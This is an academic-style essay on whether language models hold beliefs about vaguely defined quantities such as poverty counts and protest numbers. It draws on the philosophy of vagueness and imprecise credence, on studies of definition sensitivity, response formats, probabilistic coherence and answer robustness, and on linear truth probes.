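Another response is to decline the question. Dorr's example in *Vagueness Without Ignorance* is a glass that is two-thirds full. People are reluctant to say whether it is "pretty full", and Dorr points out that someone who knew all the relevant facts would be just as reluctant. Their reluctance therefore differs from that of a juror who suspends judgement while waiting for more evidence.

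Suspending judgement also differs from having a credence of exactly 0.5. If Frida grew by a millimetre, someone who had been at exactly 0.5 should now think it slightly more likely than not that she is tall. Someone who had suspended judgement could go on suspending it. The forum post *Should you go with your best guess?* defends this kind of insensitivity with a different example. A person who can't tell whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe may still be unable to tell after an open letter in favour of a pause gains another 6,000 signatures. The post adds that a best guess given under pressure need not be what the person believes. This matters for experiments on models because many prompts require an answer that is only a single number.

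J. Robert G. Williams, Santorio's co-author, has suggested that philosophers can't agree on the right attitude because there isn't one. Bowen (2023), in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, summarises his view as "normative silence", meaning that no norm, logical or otherwise, determines what to think of an indeterminate claim. Bowen is less permissive, letting people choose only among attitudes that probability theory already allows.

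Even if no norm settles what to believe, people still have to act. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, imagines a selfish man called Alpha who is about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega will be Alpha. A broker offers Alpha the chance to give up $100 now so that Omega receives thousands. Williams assigns the outcomes these values for Alpha:

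| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

Whether Alpha would survive is indeterminate, so he has no probability of survival to use in calculating expected value. If the probability were 50 percent, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. If Alpha faced the offer many times, he might always accept, always refuse, accept once the prize was large enough, or sometimes accept and sometimes refuse the same offer. Williams develops a theory on which the last pattern is rational. Alpha resolves the indeterminacy arbitrarily when he has to, but his earlier choices constrain his later ones.

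### Santorio and Williams's triviality result

Santorio and Williams give a short proof that challenges anyone who prefers middling credence to Field's near-zero credence. It starts from *Certainty*, the principle that if you are certain of a claim, you should be certain that it is determinately true. If you were certain that Frida is tall, you would bet on it at any odds, and it would be strange to do that while suspecting that she was only borderline.

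1. Imagine learning for certain that Frida is tall. Your credence that she is tall is now 1.
2. Your new state of mind is still rational, so Certainty applies to it. You are now also certain that she is determinately tall.
3. If learning one claim would make you certain of another, you should already be at least as confident of the other. (If learning that an animal is a spaniel would make you certain it is a dog, you can't now find "spaniel" more likely than "dog".) So your present credence that Frida is determinately tall is at least as high as your present credence that she is tall.
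4. But you are in fact certain that she is borderline, so your present credence that she is determinately tall is 0. Your credence that she is tall must therefore be 0 as well.

With Cr for credence and det A for "determinately A", the first three steps give Cr(A | A) = 1, Cr(det A | A) = 1 and Cr(det A) ≥ Cr(A). The same reasoning applies to "Frida is not tall". So Field's conclusion follows from principles that many of his opponents accept.

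Santorio and Williams don't want to accept that every indeterminate claim should be rejected completely. Some philosophers think claims about the future are indeterminate until things happen. If they are right, this rule would require you to reject "I will catch the train this afternoon" completely, and planning would be difficult.

Avoiding the conclusion requires denying one of the steps. The first is very hard to deny, and denying the third means changing the usual relation between conditional and unconditional credence. One might instead weaken Certainty. Someone looking along a row of roses that shades from red to orange might be certain that a particular rose is red but only nearly certain that it is determinately red. But Santorio and Williams show that a version of the proof with "nearly certain" still ends with a credence near 0, so weakening Certainty in this way does not allow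 a credence of 0.5.

The remaining step, the second, fails if learning a claim always involves learning that it is determinate, because then nobody can learn an indeterminate claim outright. Santorio and Williams describe this view as highly controversial, since much of what people learn from their senses and from one another seems to be vague. It is easier to accept for statistics. Someone who reads in a newspaper that more than 750 million people are extremely poor learns that the count is above 750 million under whatever poverty line the newspaper's source used. That is a determinate fact, even if the newspaper doesn't name the line. The reader has not learned the unqualified claim, so the proof does not apply, and a middling credence in that claim remains possible.

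### Imprecise credence

All of this assumes that a person's confidence in a claim is a single number. A person has an *imprecise credence* when it takes a set of probabilities to represent their confidence. Mahtani, in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, compares a fair coin with a neighbour's kitchen cupboard. Your credence that the coin will land heads is 0.5. Your credence that the neighbour has at least one tin of sardines is not obviously 0.352 rather than 0.353, and if you had to name a figure, you would pick one arbitrarily. Many philosophers would represent your state with a set of probability functions, some giving the sardine claim a probability of 0.2, some 0.8 and others something in between. On this view, you believe whatever is true of all the functions, for instance that the neighbour is more likely to have at least one tin than to have more than ten.

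Such a state can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a bet costs £0.35 and pays £1 if there are sardines. The rule philosophers call Caprice allows you to take or refuse the bet, because it is good according to some functions in the set and bad according to others. Under Maximin, you choose the option whose worst expected result is better. The worst expected result of taking the bet is 0.2 × £1 − £0.35 = −£0.15, and refusing it is worth nothing, so you should refuse.

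Roger White's *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) gives the best-known objection. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim p is true, so your credence in it is "mushy", running from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin lands with "p" showing. You now know that it landed heads if and only if p is true, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in p. It seems that your credence in heads has to spread from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, although you knew the coin was fair and have apparently learned nothing about how it fell. Worse, the same would have happened if "not p" had come up, so you could have predicted the change before the toss.

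James Joyce, a leading defender of imprecise credence, replies that you did learn something: heads and p are either both true or both false. Each function in the set adjusts sensibly to this. One that gave p a probability of 0.9 now gives heads 0.9, and would have given it 0.1 if "not p" had come up. You could foresee that the probabilities for heads would spread out, but not where any one function would end up, so there was no later opinion you should have adopted in advance. That seems right, though it is still uncomfortable to lose a well-justified credence of 0.5 in heads.

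White's case is a weaker objection to imprecision that comes from definitions. It requires a friend who knows which of "p" and "not p" is true and writes the true one on the heads side of a coin. If p is "more than 750 million people were extremely poor in 2024", the friend must first choose a poverty line, and that choice makes the claim definitely true or false.

Lyon (2017) discusses a related complaint, the *inductive learning problem*. A person who starts with the widest possible set of probability functions may never learn anything, because whatever the evidence, some function in the set will barely change in response. This is a defect when the question is well defined, as it is with sardines. But when the spread comes from rival definitions, more evidence about household consumption shouldn't remove it.

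Mahtani explores an alternative on which you have a single credence about the sardines, but the word "credence" is vague, so it is indeterminate which number it is. She compares it to a resting heart rate. Your heart beats at one rate when you lie down in a cool room and at another when you sit in a warm one, and no exact figure is *the* resting rate. You still have a resting heart rate, and it is plainly above 20 beats a minute and below 200. Similarly, Mahtani argues, the fact that people give varying numbers when pressed doesn't show that they have no credence.

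### From claims to quantities

A belief about a quantity involves many claims at once, one for each number that the quantity might exceed. Suppose there are n admissible definitions. One way to combine them is a *mixture*:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

Here Pᵢ(A) is the probability of claim A when its words have the meaning that definition i gives them. The weights w₁ to wₙ are not negative and add up to 1. If the quantity has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² under definition i, then its overall mean is μ = Σwᵢμᵢ, and its variance splits into two parts:

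total variance = Σwᵢσᵢ² + Σwᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The first sum is the uncertainty within definitions, which better data can reduce. The second sum is the disagreement between definitions, which corresponds to definitional uncertainty.

The number of protests in a city last year depends on what counts as a protest. In this example, which uses invented figures, one definition counts every gathering of at least 20 people, and the best estimate under it is 300 protests with a standard deviation of 20. The other counts only gatherings of at least 100 people, and the best estimate under it is 100 protests with a standard deviation of 10. The first definition has a weight of 0.6 and the second has a weight of 0.4.

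- The overall mean is 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 100 = 220.
- The variance within definitions is 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 100 = 280.
- The variance between definitions is 0.6 × 80² + 0.4 × 120² = 9,600.

The total variance is 9,880, which gives a standard deviation of about 99, and 97 percent of that variance comes from the difference between the definitions. If a much better survey halved the standard deviation under each definition, the overall standard deviation would fall only from 99 to 98.

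The mean is a strange thing to report. If the estimates under each definition are normally distributed, the chance that the number of protests lies between 200 and 240 is less than one in a thousand, so someone who answered "about 220" would be almost sure the number was wrong by either definition. The mixture also gives "there were more than 200 protests" a probability of about 0.6, although the claim is almost certainly true by one definition and almost certainly false by the other.

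### What the weights could mean

The 0.6 might be a guess about what the person asking has in mind, which would make it an ordinary probability. A police officer planning road closures probably means large gatherings, so learning that the officer is asking should change the weights on the possible definitions. One could also ask which sort of protest is meant. On this reading, a mixed credence of 0.6 is sensible, but much of it concerns the speaker rather than the protests. Many speakers also have no definition in mind, so there may be nothing to guess.

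Alternatively, the weights might reflect a view about which definition is best. Bob and Cam could then know the same facts but weigh the definitions differently. But Williams, in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, gives a reason to distrust the resulting average. Say you are half confident that a colour patch in a bag is clearly red and half confident that it is on the border between red and orange. If "red" covers the borderline shade, you should be certain that the patch is red. If it doesn't, your credence should be 0.5. The average, 0.75, is wrong either way. For the same reason, someone who has settled on neither definition of a protest should not be 0.6 confident that there were more than 200.

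This objection counts against weights that represent a preference among definitions, unless there is a fact about which definition is best and the person is uncertain what it is. Many people would deny that there is such a fact for a contested concept such as poverty. The objection doesn't apply to weights that represent a guess about what the speaker meant, because someone who is unsure which of two questions they heard can reasonably be 60 percent confident that the answer is yes.

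If the weights are meaningless, so are the overall mean and the total variance. That leaves a separate estimate under each definition, with its own uncertainty, a range from roughly 100 to roughly 300 protests, and the claims that hold under every definition, such as that there were more than 50. This is again imprecise credence, with one probability function for each definition. If the evidence under each definition is too limited for a precise probability, each definition needs a set of functions, and the whole state is a set of sets. Bowen proposes that structure for indeterminate claims in general.

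A language model could still give different answers in fixed proportions, but those proportions might only reflect how often writers of its training text used each definition.

### What each attitude predicts

Suppose a model knows how many people were extremely poor in 2024 under each of the two poverty lines, and a researcher asks for the number without specifying a line. The answer we should expect depends on the model's attitude.

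| Attitude | Likely answer | Further sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| One middling belief, averaged over definitions | One number, about 680 million with equal weights | The number moves gradually as the context favours one line |
| Imprecise credence | A range, about 540 to 817 million | The ends match the counts under the two lines |
| A belief for each definition and none without | Two figures, each with its line | Each figure stays put when the wording changes |
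| Near-zero credence in each answer, or suspended judgement | Refusal of the question | The model answers readily once someone names a line |
| An arbitrary choice of definition | 540 million in some conversations, 817 million in others | The model keeps to its choice within a conversation and gives nothing in between |

A model's answer alone seldom shows what attitude it holds. The model may refuse because its developers trained it to be cautious, or give a range because ranges sound careful. If it gives a single number, such as "about 700 million", it might be averaging the two counts or remembering the Bank's figure from before the revision.

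Only the first attitude would lead a model to give one stable number because of what it believes, and that attitude is one of the harder ones to defend. So the lack of a stable number is not by itself evidence that the model has no belief. Schwitzgebel's first condition, that a believer consistently gives about the same figure when asked directly, suits questions with one right answer. For the poverty count, it would rule out as believers people who know the subject well and answer "it depends on the line".

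The lack of a settled definition does not excuse every kind of instability in a model's answers. If a researcher fixed the extreme poverty line at $3.00 and named the year, and the model's answers still ranged from 200 million to 3 billion, the definition could not explain the spread.

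## If a model gives the same answer however it is asked, does it believe it?

Suppose a model answers with roughly 820 million whenever a researcher asks how many people live on less than $3.00 a day. How much evidence of belief this provides depends on what the researcher varied. Repeating the identical question a hundred times mainly measures how much randomness the software adds. Changing something that shouldn't affect a believer's answer is more informative.

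The researcher could ask for the same number in different words, such as "How many people live on less than $3.00 a day?" and "What is the size of the population consuming under $3.00 daily?" The belief is about people and what they consume, however it is worded, so someone who holds it should give the same answer to both questions.

A researcher can also vary the response format by asking for a number, offering multiple-choice answers, reading the token probabilities, or asking the model how likely it would be to choose each option. If the model had an answer before it reported one, every format should reveal the same answer.

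Researchers can also ask logically related questions. Someone who believes that about 820 million people live below $3.00 should accept that more than 500 million do, and shouldn't say that fewer people live below $4.00 than below $3.00. People draw such conclusions because they reason with what they believe, whereas a model can repeat a memorised sentence without connecting it to anything else.

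All of these checks are harder when the quantity is ill-defined. If a researcher replaces "protest" with "demonstration", a picket line of nurses may no longer count, which would change the question. A multiple-choice list that includes 540 million and 817 million hints at two poverty lines that aren't in the question. So the researcher needs to know how much the answers change with wording alone and how much they change with meaning.

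### Rewording a definition and replacing it

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, measured both kinds of change on the same texts. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example to decide whether a news report describes a protest. They put a definition in the prompt and treat the labels as the result of applying it. But the model also learned a notion of protest in training and might be using that instead.

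The study covered six concepts and took 25 definitions of them from published codebooks and research, five for protest and four for each of the others. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 each labelled every text. They could include a text, exclude it, or call it indeterminate if it lacked a fact the definition required, such as the size of the crowd. Prompts for the same concept differed only in the definition. Mamaev and colleagues also paraphrased seven of the definitions twice each without changing their rules, which made 39 prompts in all.

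For any two prompts d and d′, the disagreement rate is

δ(d, d′) = texts labelled differently under d and d′ / texts labelled under both.

*Definition sensitivity* is the average of this rate over all pairs of competing definitions of a concept. The *paraphrase floor* is the average over pairs of wordings of the same definition. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the three models.

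| Concept | Definition sensitivity (%) | Paraphrase floor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1 | 5.6–12.0 |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7 | 11.7–15.2 |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1 | 10.9–13.9 |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0 | 1.4–2.2 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4 | 7.6–11.8 |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0 | 4.9–22.2 |

For every concept and every model, replacing the definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as rewording it did. The models were therefore responding to the definition's content as well as its phrasing.

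Part of the floor remains even when the wording stays the same. When Mamaev and colleagues gave Sonnet some of the assassination texts again with an identical prompt, 12.2 percent of its labels changed, about as many as when they reworded the definition. For protest, 5.0 percent changed on a repeat and 12.0 percent on a rewording, so the wording made some difference there.

When the definition changes, the labels should also change in the right direction. One definition of assassination came from the Global Terrorism Database, and another was the same except that the victim had to die. Any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one. Of the texts that each model included under the stricter definition, it included 90.4 to 95.5 percent under the looser one. The models mostly followed the definitions, but they gave contradictory labels to the other 4.5 to 9.6 percent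 of these texts.

### How many protests are in the same 3,249 texts?

All three models labelled the same 3,249 texts under each of the five protest definitions. The table shows the percentage of texts each model included, and the last column gives Gemma's percentages as approximate counts.

| Source of the definition | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet | Gemma's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive (CNTS) | 9.1 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 296 |
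| Mass Mobilization Protest Data | 11.4 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 370 |
| Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED) | 29.7 | 22.4 | 54.4 | 965 |
| Crowd Counting Consortium, 2024 | 61.3 | 57.6 | 70.3 | 1,992 |
| Crowd Counting Consortium, 2021 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 72.0 | 2,229 |

Gemma counted over seven times as many protests in the same texts under the loosest definition as under the strictest. In one text, about a dozen people gathered outside a high school to demand that a school board member resign. All three models included it under ACLED's definition, which requires only three participants, and excluded it under the Mass Mobilization definition, citing its minimum of 50.

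The three models put the definitions in the same order, as one would expect if they were all applying the rules. But they still disagreed with each other when a definition was named. Under ACLED's definition, Sonnet included more than twice as many texts as Qwen. Sonnet was also less consistent with this definition, and rewording it changed 16.5 percent of its labels.

Even under one definition, the count depends on how indeterminate texts are treated. Gemma labeled 63.2 percent of the texts indeterminate under the CNTS definition. Counting them as non-protests gives a total of 296, while counting them all as protests gives about 2,350, which is more than Gemma included under the loosest definition. Mamaev and colleagues point out that definitions seldom include a rule for such texts.

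The Crowd Counting Consortium's revision is a useful test because the same organisation wrote both versions. The 2024 edition no longer counts labour strikes or the pickets of striking workers. Gemma moved 264 texts from included to excluded and only 10 the other way, as a model applying the rule should. Sonnet moved 309 from included to excluded and 14 the other way, but its total of included texts fell by only about 55, so a net 240 or so must have moved from indeterminate to included. It is not obvious why a stricter rule would have that effect.

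### What the percentages can hide

The highest figures in the study, a sensitivity of 61.0 percent and a floor of 22.2 percent, come from Sonnet's labels for fake news, and neither is very informative about individual texts. The texts were single-sentence claims, which don't supply the facts about the publishing outlet that some definitions of fake news depend on. Sonnet responded by giving nearly every text the same label. Under one definition it excluded them all, and under two others it called them all indeterminate, so any two prompts with different blanket labels disagreed on almost every text.

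Sonnet also received its texts in batches of up to 50 and seems to have given every text in a batch the same label. It labeled four of the twelve batches indeterminate and excluded the rest under the original wording of one definition, but excluded all twelve under both paraphrases. The floor of 22.2 percent comes entirely from those four batches. When Mamaev and colleagues submitted one of them again, all 50 labels changed. The sample was in effect twelve batches, not 600 texts, and the plausible range for the floor is 5.6 to 38.9 percent.

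For hate speech, the sensitivity figure misleads in the opposite way, by making the definition seem less important than it is. Sonnet counted 0.7 percent of the 600 texts as hate speech under one definition and 3.3 percent under another, or about 4 texts against 20. Its sensitivity was only 2.9 percent because the texts were a random sample of online comments, and most were clearly harmless under any definition. Anyone interested in a total should look at the totals as well as the share of labels that changed.

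Labelling texts is also a different task from estimating a total. A model can apply a rule well to a report it is given without having any belief about how many protests took place last year, and it may give an annual total by recalling a published figure without applying a rule. Counting the labelled reports wouldn't reliably give the total either, because several reports can describe one protest and many protests go unreported. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases for protest and assassination, so their percentages aren't estimates of how common these events are. Every prompt also contained a definition, so the study did not test figures given without one.

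The comparison between rewording and redefinition still works for totals. A researcher could ask a model for the number of people below the $3.00 poverty line in 2024, using ten different wordings, then do the same for the $2.38 line. If rewording shifts the answers by 20 million and changing the line shifts them by about 277 million, the gap between the published counts, the model's answers distinguish the two quantities. If rewording shifts them by 300 million, the researcher can't tell what quantity the answers refer to.

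If a model believes a figure for a quantity, its answer should stay the same when the question is reworded but change when the quantity is redefined. A model can therefore be too consistent. Suppose it answers "about 700 million" when asked how many people live in poverty, whether the question sets the poverty line at $2.15, $3.00 or $8.00 a day. This is evidence that the model associates the number with poverty in general and doesn't believe it about any of the three quantities in particular.

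### Does the response format matter?

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, compared several formats on one question. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that it was in a shop and could buy Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents. The model made 1,000 choices at each price.

Below 30 cents, the model almost always chose Pampers. Above that, it generally chose Pampers less often as the price rose, and about half the time at 34 cents. Sun and Zhang then asked the model for the probability that it would choose each option. Its answer for Pampers was between 42 and 49 percent at every price, including 25 cents, where it had chosen Pampers nearly every time.

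We can't easily tell which of these is the model's real view. Sun and Zhang suggest that models, like many people, may be unable to put the strength of their preferences into words. The model might also have taken the second question to be about shoppers in general. Either way, the stated number and the choices did not measure the same thing. Requiring a one-word answer also made the model's choices respond more sharply to price than when it could phrase its answer freely.

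The token probabilities, by contrast, matched the choices almost perfectly. This was bound to happen because, as Sun and Zhang prove, an option's average probability at the deciding token equals its long-run share of the choices when the software samples in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Reading the probabilities gives the same information as repeated sampling, and in this experiment it needed roughly a twentieth as many runs. But the two methods agree because of how the software picks words, and they would also agree for a model that believed nothing.

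The paper calls these token probabilities "model belief", which Sun and Zhang say is only a convenient label. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, likewise uses "beliefs" for the probabilities that models state, without assuming that anything inside the models corresponds to them. These researchers do not mean such words literally, though Keeling and Street are probably right that many others do.

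Researchers can also ask a model for more than one number. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared a single estimate with five estimates that the model weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In one item, the model read about Tomasz, who spends his weekends photographing birds, and judged how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, it gave 2 percent. Its five estimates ran from 0.5 to 5 percent, and their weighted average was 1.925 percent.

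The two formats did not always agree so closely. Jhang planned 45 tests in advance, some comparing formats and others looking for familiar biases in judgement. Eleven found a reliable effect, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had decided would matter. In that test, gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the correct answer was 100 percent. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one increased its average error by more than 10 percentage points. The same change reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error by about 4 points.

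A later experiment tested whether errors rose because the model was asked for weights or because the weights were used to average its estimates. Asking for weights increased the errors on three measures by 2 to 4 points compared with asking for five unweighted estimates. Using the weights to average estimates the model had already given, instead of counting each equally, changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. The increase therefore came from the request, which led the model to produce different estimates.

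These effects are mostly small, and a shift from 2 to 1.925 percent is no reason to deny that a model has a belief. With an ill-defined quantity, a list of estimates could even be more informative than a single number. Five poverty counts might be five guesses at the count for one poverty line, or they might be the counts for five different lines. To find out which, the researcher has to ask what each number is a count of.

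### Do answers to related questions fit together?

Early work on this question found that they often did not. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used identities that any coherent set of probabilities must satisfy. For example,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

The models' judgements often violated such rules, in much the same ways as people's do. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events it rated as moderately likely and less for those it rated near 0 or 1. Human judgements vary in the same way.

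Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, added a comparison that matters more for belief. They asked related questions about future events, sometimes in separate conversations and sometimes all in one. The table shows answers Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate conversations.

| What coherence requires | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins: 55% |
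| A stronger claim is no more likely than a weaker one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% |
| The same event has the same probability in any words | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

Each row allows a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If someone will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a Democrat wins, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if anyone else wins, they can be sold both. They spend $1.05 and get back $1 whoever wins.

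Filbry and colleagues tested three models on ten scenarios for each rule. In separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half the scenarios. Within a single conversation, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10 percent, and Gemma 4 31B violated a rule in only one of 30 scenarios.

The figure for separate conversations probably overstates the problem. It includes every deviation, however small, and the software chose each answer partly at random, so a model with a settled view could easily give 30 percent once and 35 percent the next time. At least one pair of questions was also not quite equivalent. One question was whether courts would "block" certain restrictions on postal voting, and the other was whether they would "strike down" those restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without ever striking it down, so a model that gives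 the two events different probabilities may not be contradicting itself.

The result within a conversation helps people use the model's probabilities more than it helps them learn what the model believes. A model that has just given a claim a probability of 35 percent can see that number and reply 65 percent when asked about the negation. Novelists keep the population of an invented town consistent between chapters in much the same way, by checking what they have already written. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that separate conversations share.

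Another test is whether a model's probabilities change consistently with evidence. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a city had more than 300 protests last year, counting gatherings of at least 20 people. It is then given a police report, which it rates as four times as likely if there were more than 300 protests than if there were not. By Bayes' theorem, its new probability should be 0.8. If it gives 0.65, its answers are inconsistent.

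Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, used a method of this kind with four competing hypotheses at a time. They compared models' revised probabilities with those implied by the models' earlier answers. The models updated nearly correctly when the evidence was presented in some ways, but seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb when it was presented in others. Surprisingly, the rule of thumb often gave better results on practical tasks than an exact calculation from the models' own numbers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that those numbers describe the world badly.

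This makes coherence harder to use as a test of belief. When a model's direct answer is better than the one its stated probabilities imply, making the model more coherent would lose some of the information in its direct answer. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) reports other experiments in which models' estimates often got worse after the models received extra information.

Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger models without chatbot training updated more coherently than smaller ones. Time to reason also helps. In one of Filbry and colleagues' problems about invented proteins, the correct probability for the most likely answer was 0.967. Gemma gave 0.643 when it had to reply at once and 0.967 when it could work through the calculation first. But that prompt supplied every number Gemma needed, so the improvement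 shows that it can calculate. It would have done the same calculation for proteins it had no views about.

### Agreement without belief

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 factual questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. In one case, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer when shown messages in which other AI agents agreed on Jacob Palis.

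Xu and colleagues think that a robust belief should be connected to related facts, so they asked about those too. With about eight neighbouring facts for each question on average, they calculated

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p₀ is how often the model gets the original question right and p₁ to pₘ are the same for its m neighbours. If a model always answers the main question correctly but gets four neighbours right 100, 100, 90 and 40 percent of the time, its score is about 0.77.

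The score predicted which answers would hold up under pressure. Xu and colleagues took questions that models had answered with perfect consistency and compared the top 35 percent by score with the bottom 35 percent. When other agents pushed a wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the high-scoring group and by 28.8 in the low-scoring group. The other three models had similar gaps.

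Someone can believe an answer and still give way to others. A person who is fairly sure of a name may reasonably reconsider when several colleagues all remember a different one. It matters more here that answers which looked equally firm when the researchers repeated the question differed in how well they connected with anything else.

A remembered poverty statistic could easily be poorly connected to the model's other answers. A model might reply "about 700 million" however the question is worded. It might then say that this is 10 percent of humanity, which is the World Bank's newer figure. But 10 percent of the world's 8.1 billion people is 810 million. Each reply would be stable across wordings, and together they would show that the model had learned two sentences about two different poverty lines.

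Xu and colleagues used only facts that don't change over time and have one right answer. For a poverty count, the researcher would have to check the neighbouring facts separately under each definition of poverty, because the correct share of people in poverty under one poverty line is the wrong fact to check against a count under another.

Consistent answers can also hide alternatives that the model considers plausible. In 2023, Bartsch and colleagues gave OpenAI's models number sequences that more than one rule could continue. For instance, 2, 4 could be followed by 6 or by 8. The models kept to one interpretation across different prompts between 67 and 82 percent of the time on average, far more than chance. Yet their token probabilities usually showed that other answers were also fairly likely. If a model consistently gives one unqualified figure for poverty, that figure might likewise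 be the most frequent of several it could have produced, without the model having judged the others wrong.

### Belief without agreement

People who plainly have beliefs also fail these tests. In 1941, the pollster Donald Rugg reported that 46 percent of Americans thought the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 62 percent of a similar sample thought it should not "allow" them, although the two policies are the same. Americans clearly had views about free speech, but some of them may not have had a view about this particular policy.

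People break the rules of probability too. Many judge a person more likely to have two characteristics than to have the less likely of the two. Jhang cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 58.5 percent of human judgements contained errors of this kind, compared with 18.8 percent of GPT-5's. If belief required coherence, GPT-5 would have a stronger claim to having beliefs than people do. Yamin, Tang and colleagues make the general point in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) that someone can truthfully hold beliefs that do not fully follow the rules of probability.

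Survey researchers have long asked when unstable answers mean that a person has no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, which asked, among other things, whether the government should leave matters such as electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1956 answers should have predicted their 1958 answers better than their 1960 answers, but they predicted both about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority had stable opinions and that the rest were answering more or less at random. He called such answers *non-attitudes*, opinions that people give because they are asked for them.

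Others explained the same instability differently. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of it came from vague questions, which people with settled opinions could interpret differently from one interview to the next. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller proposed that most people have many conflicting considerations in mind. They answer a question from whichever ones occur to them at the time, and a news story or an earlier question can influence which ones do. On this account, people put their answers together on the spot, but from things they really think.

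Any of these explanations could apply to a model whose unqualified poverty figure keeps changing, but they predict different things. If Achen's is right, naming the poverty line should remove most of the variation. If the model has a non-attitude, its answers should keep varying even when the question specifies the line, the year and the prices. If something like Zaller's account is right, an earlier question about hunger or the World Bank should shift the answers in a predictable direction. More than one explanation may be true of the same model, which might have a firm count for $3.00 a day but only a guess for $21.50.

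The researcher also needs to know how steady a model's answers are when there is nothing to believe. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third offered an opinion on it. The researcher could similarly ask a model, in many wordings, for the value of an invented index presented as real. Some models will reply that they know of no such index. If a model instead gives figures as steady as its poverty count, the steadiness of the poverty count is no evidence that the model believes it.

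## Can a stable internal representation show what the model believes?

Suppose a model is as consistent in the value it gives for an invented index as in its poverty count. Its answers can't show whether it believes only the poverty count, but its activations might. If the model has a belief about how many people live on less than $3.00 a day, some internal state presumably represents the content of that belief, and the state should be much the same however someone words the question. Researchers usually look for such states with probes.

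### How a probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they can confidently label true or false, such as "The earth orbits the sun". They run each one through the language model and record the activations for the last token at one layer. They use the last token because a token's activations can reflect only the text up to that point. The probe receives only these numbers, not the text. Training adjusts the probe, but not the language model, until the probe's output is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The researchers then test the probe on new statements.

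A *linear* probe, the commonest kind in recent work, computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)),

where h₁ to hₙ are the activations and training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. With only two activations, 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum is 1.5 and p is 0.82. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies.

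*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that correctly classified 94 percent of unambiguous true and false statements using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. The activations therefore contain information that separates these true statements from the false ones, and the model could answer wrongly even when that information is present. But the model might never use it, and the information might be about something that only correlates with truth.

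A probe output of 0.9 measures how confidently one can predict the label from the activations, much as a forecaster might be 90 percent sure of rain after reading a barometer. It is also not the model's credence. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, training penalises the probe for bad probabilities but does not penalise the language model.

### How negation defeated the early probes

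In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on OPT 6.7b, an early open model from Facebook, using 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, elements, inventions and scientific facts. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, to check that it had found truth in general, and the probes did well.

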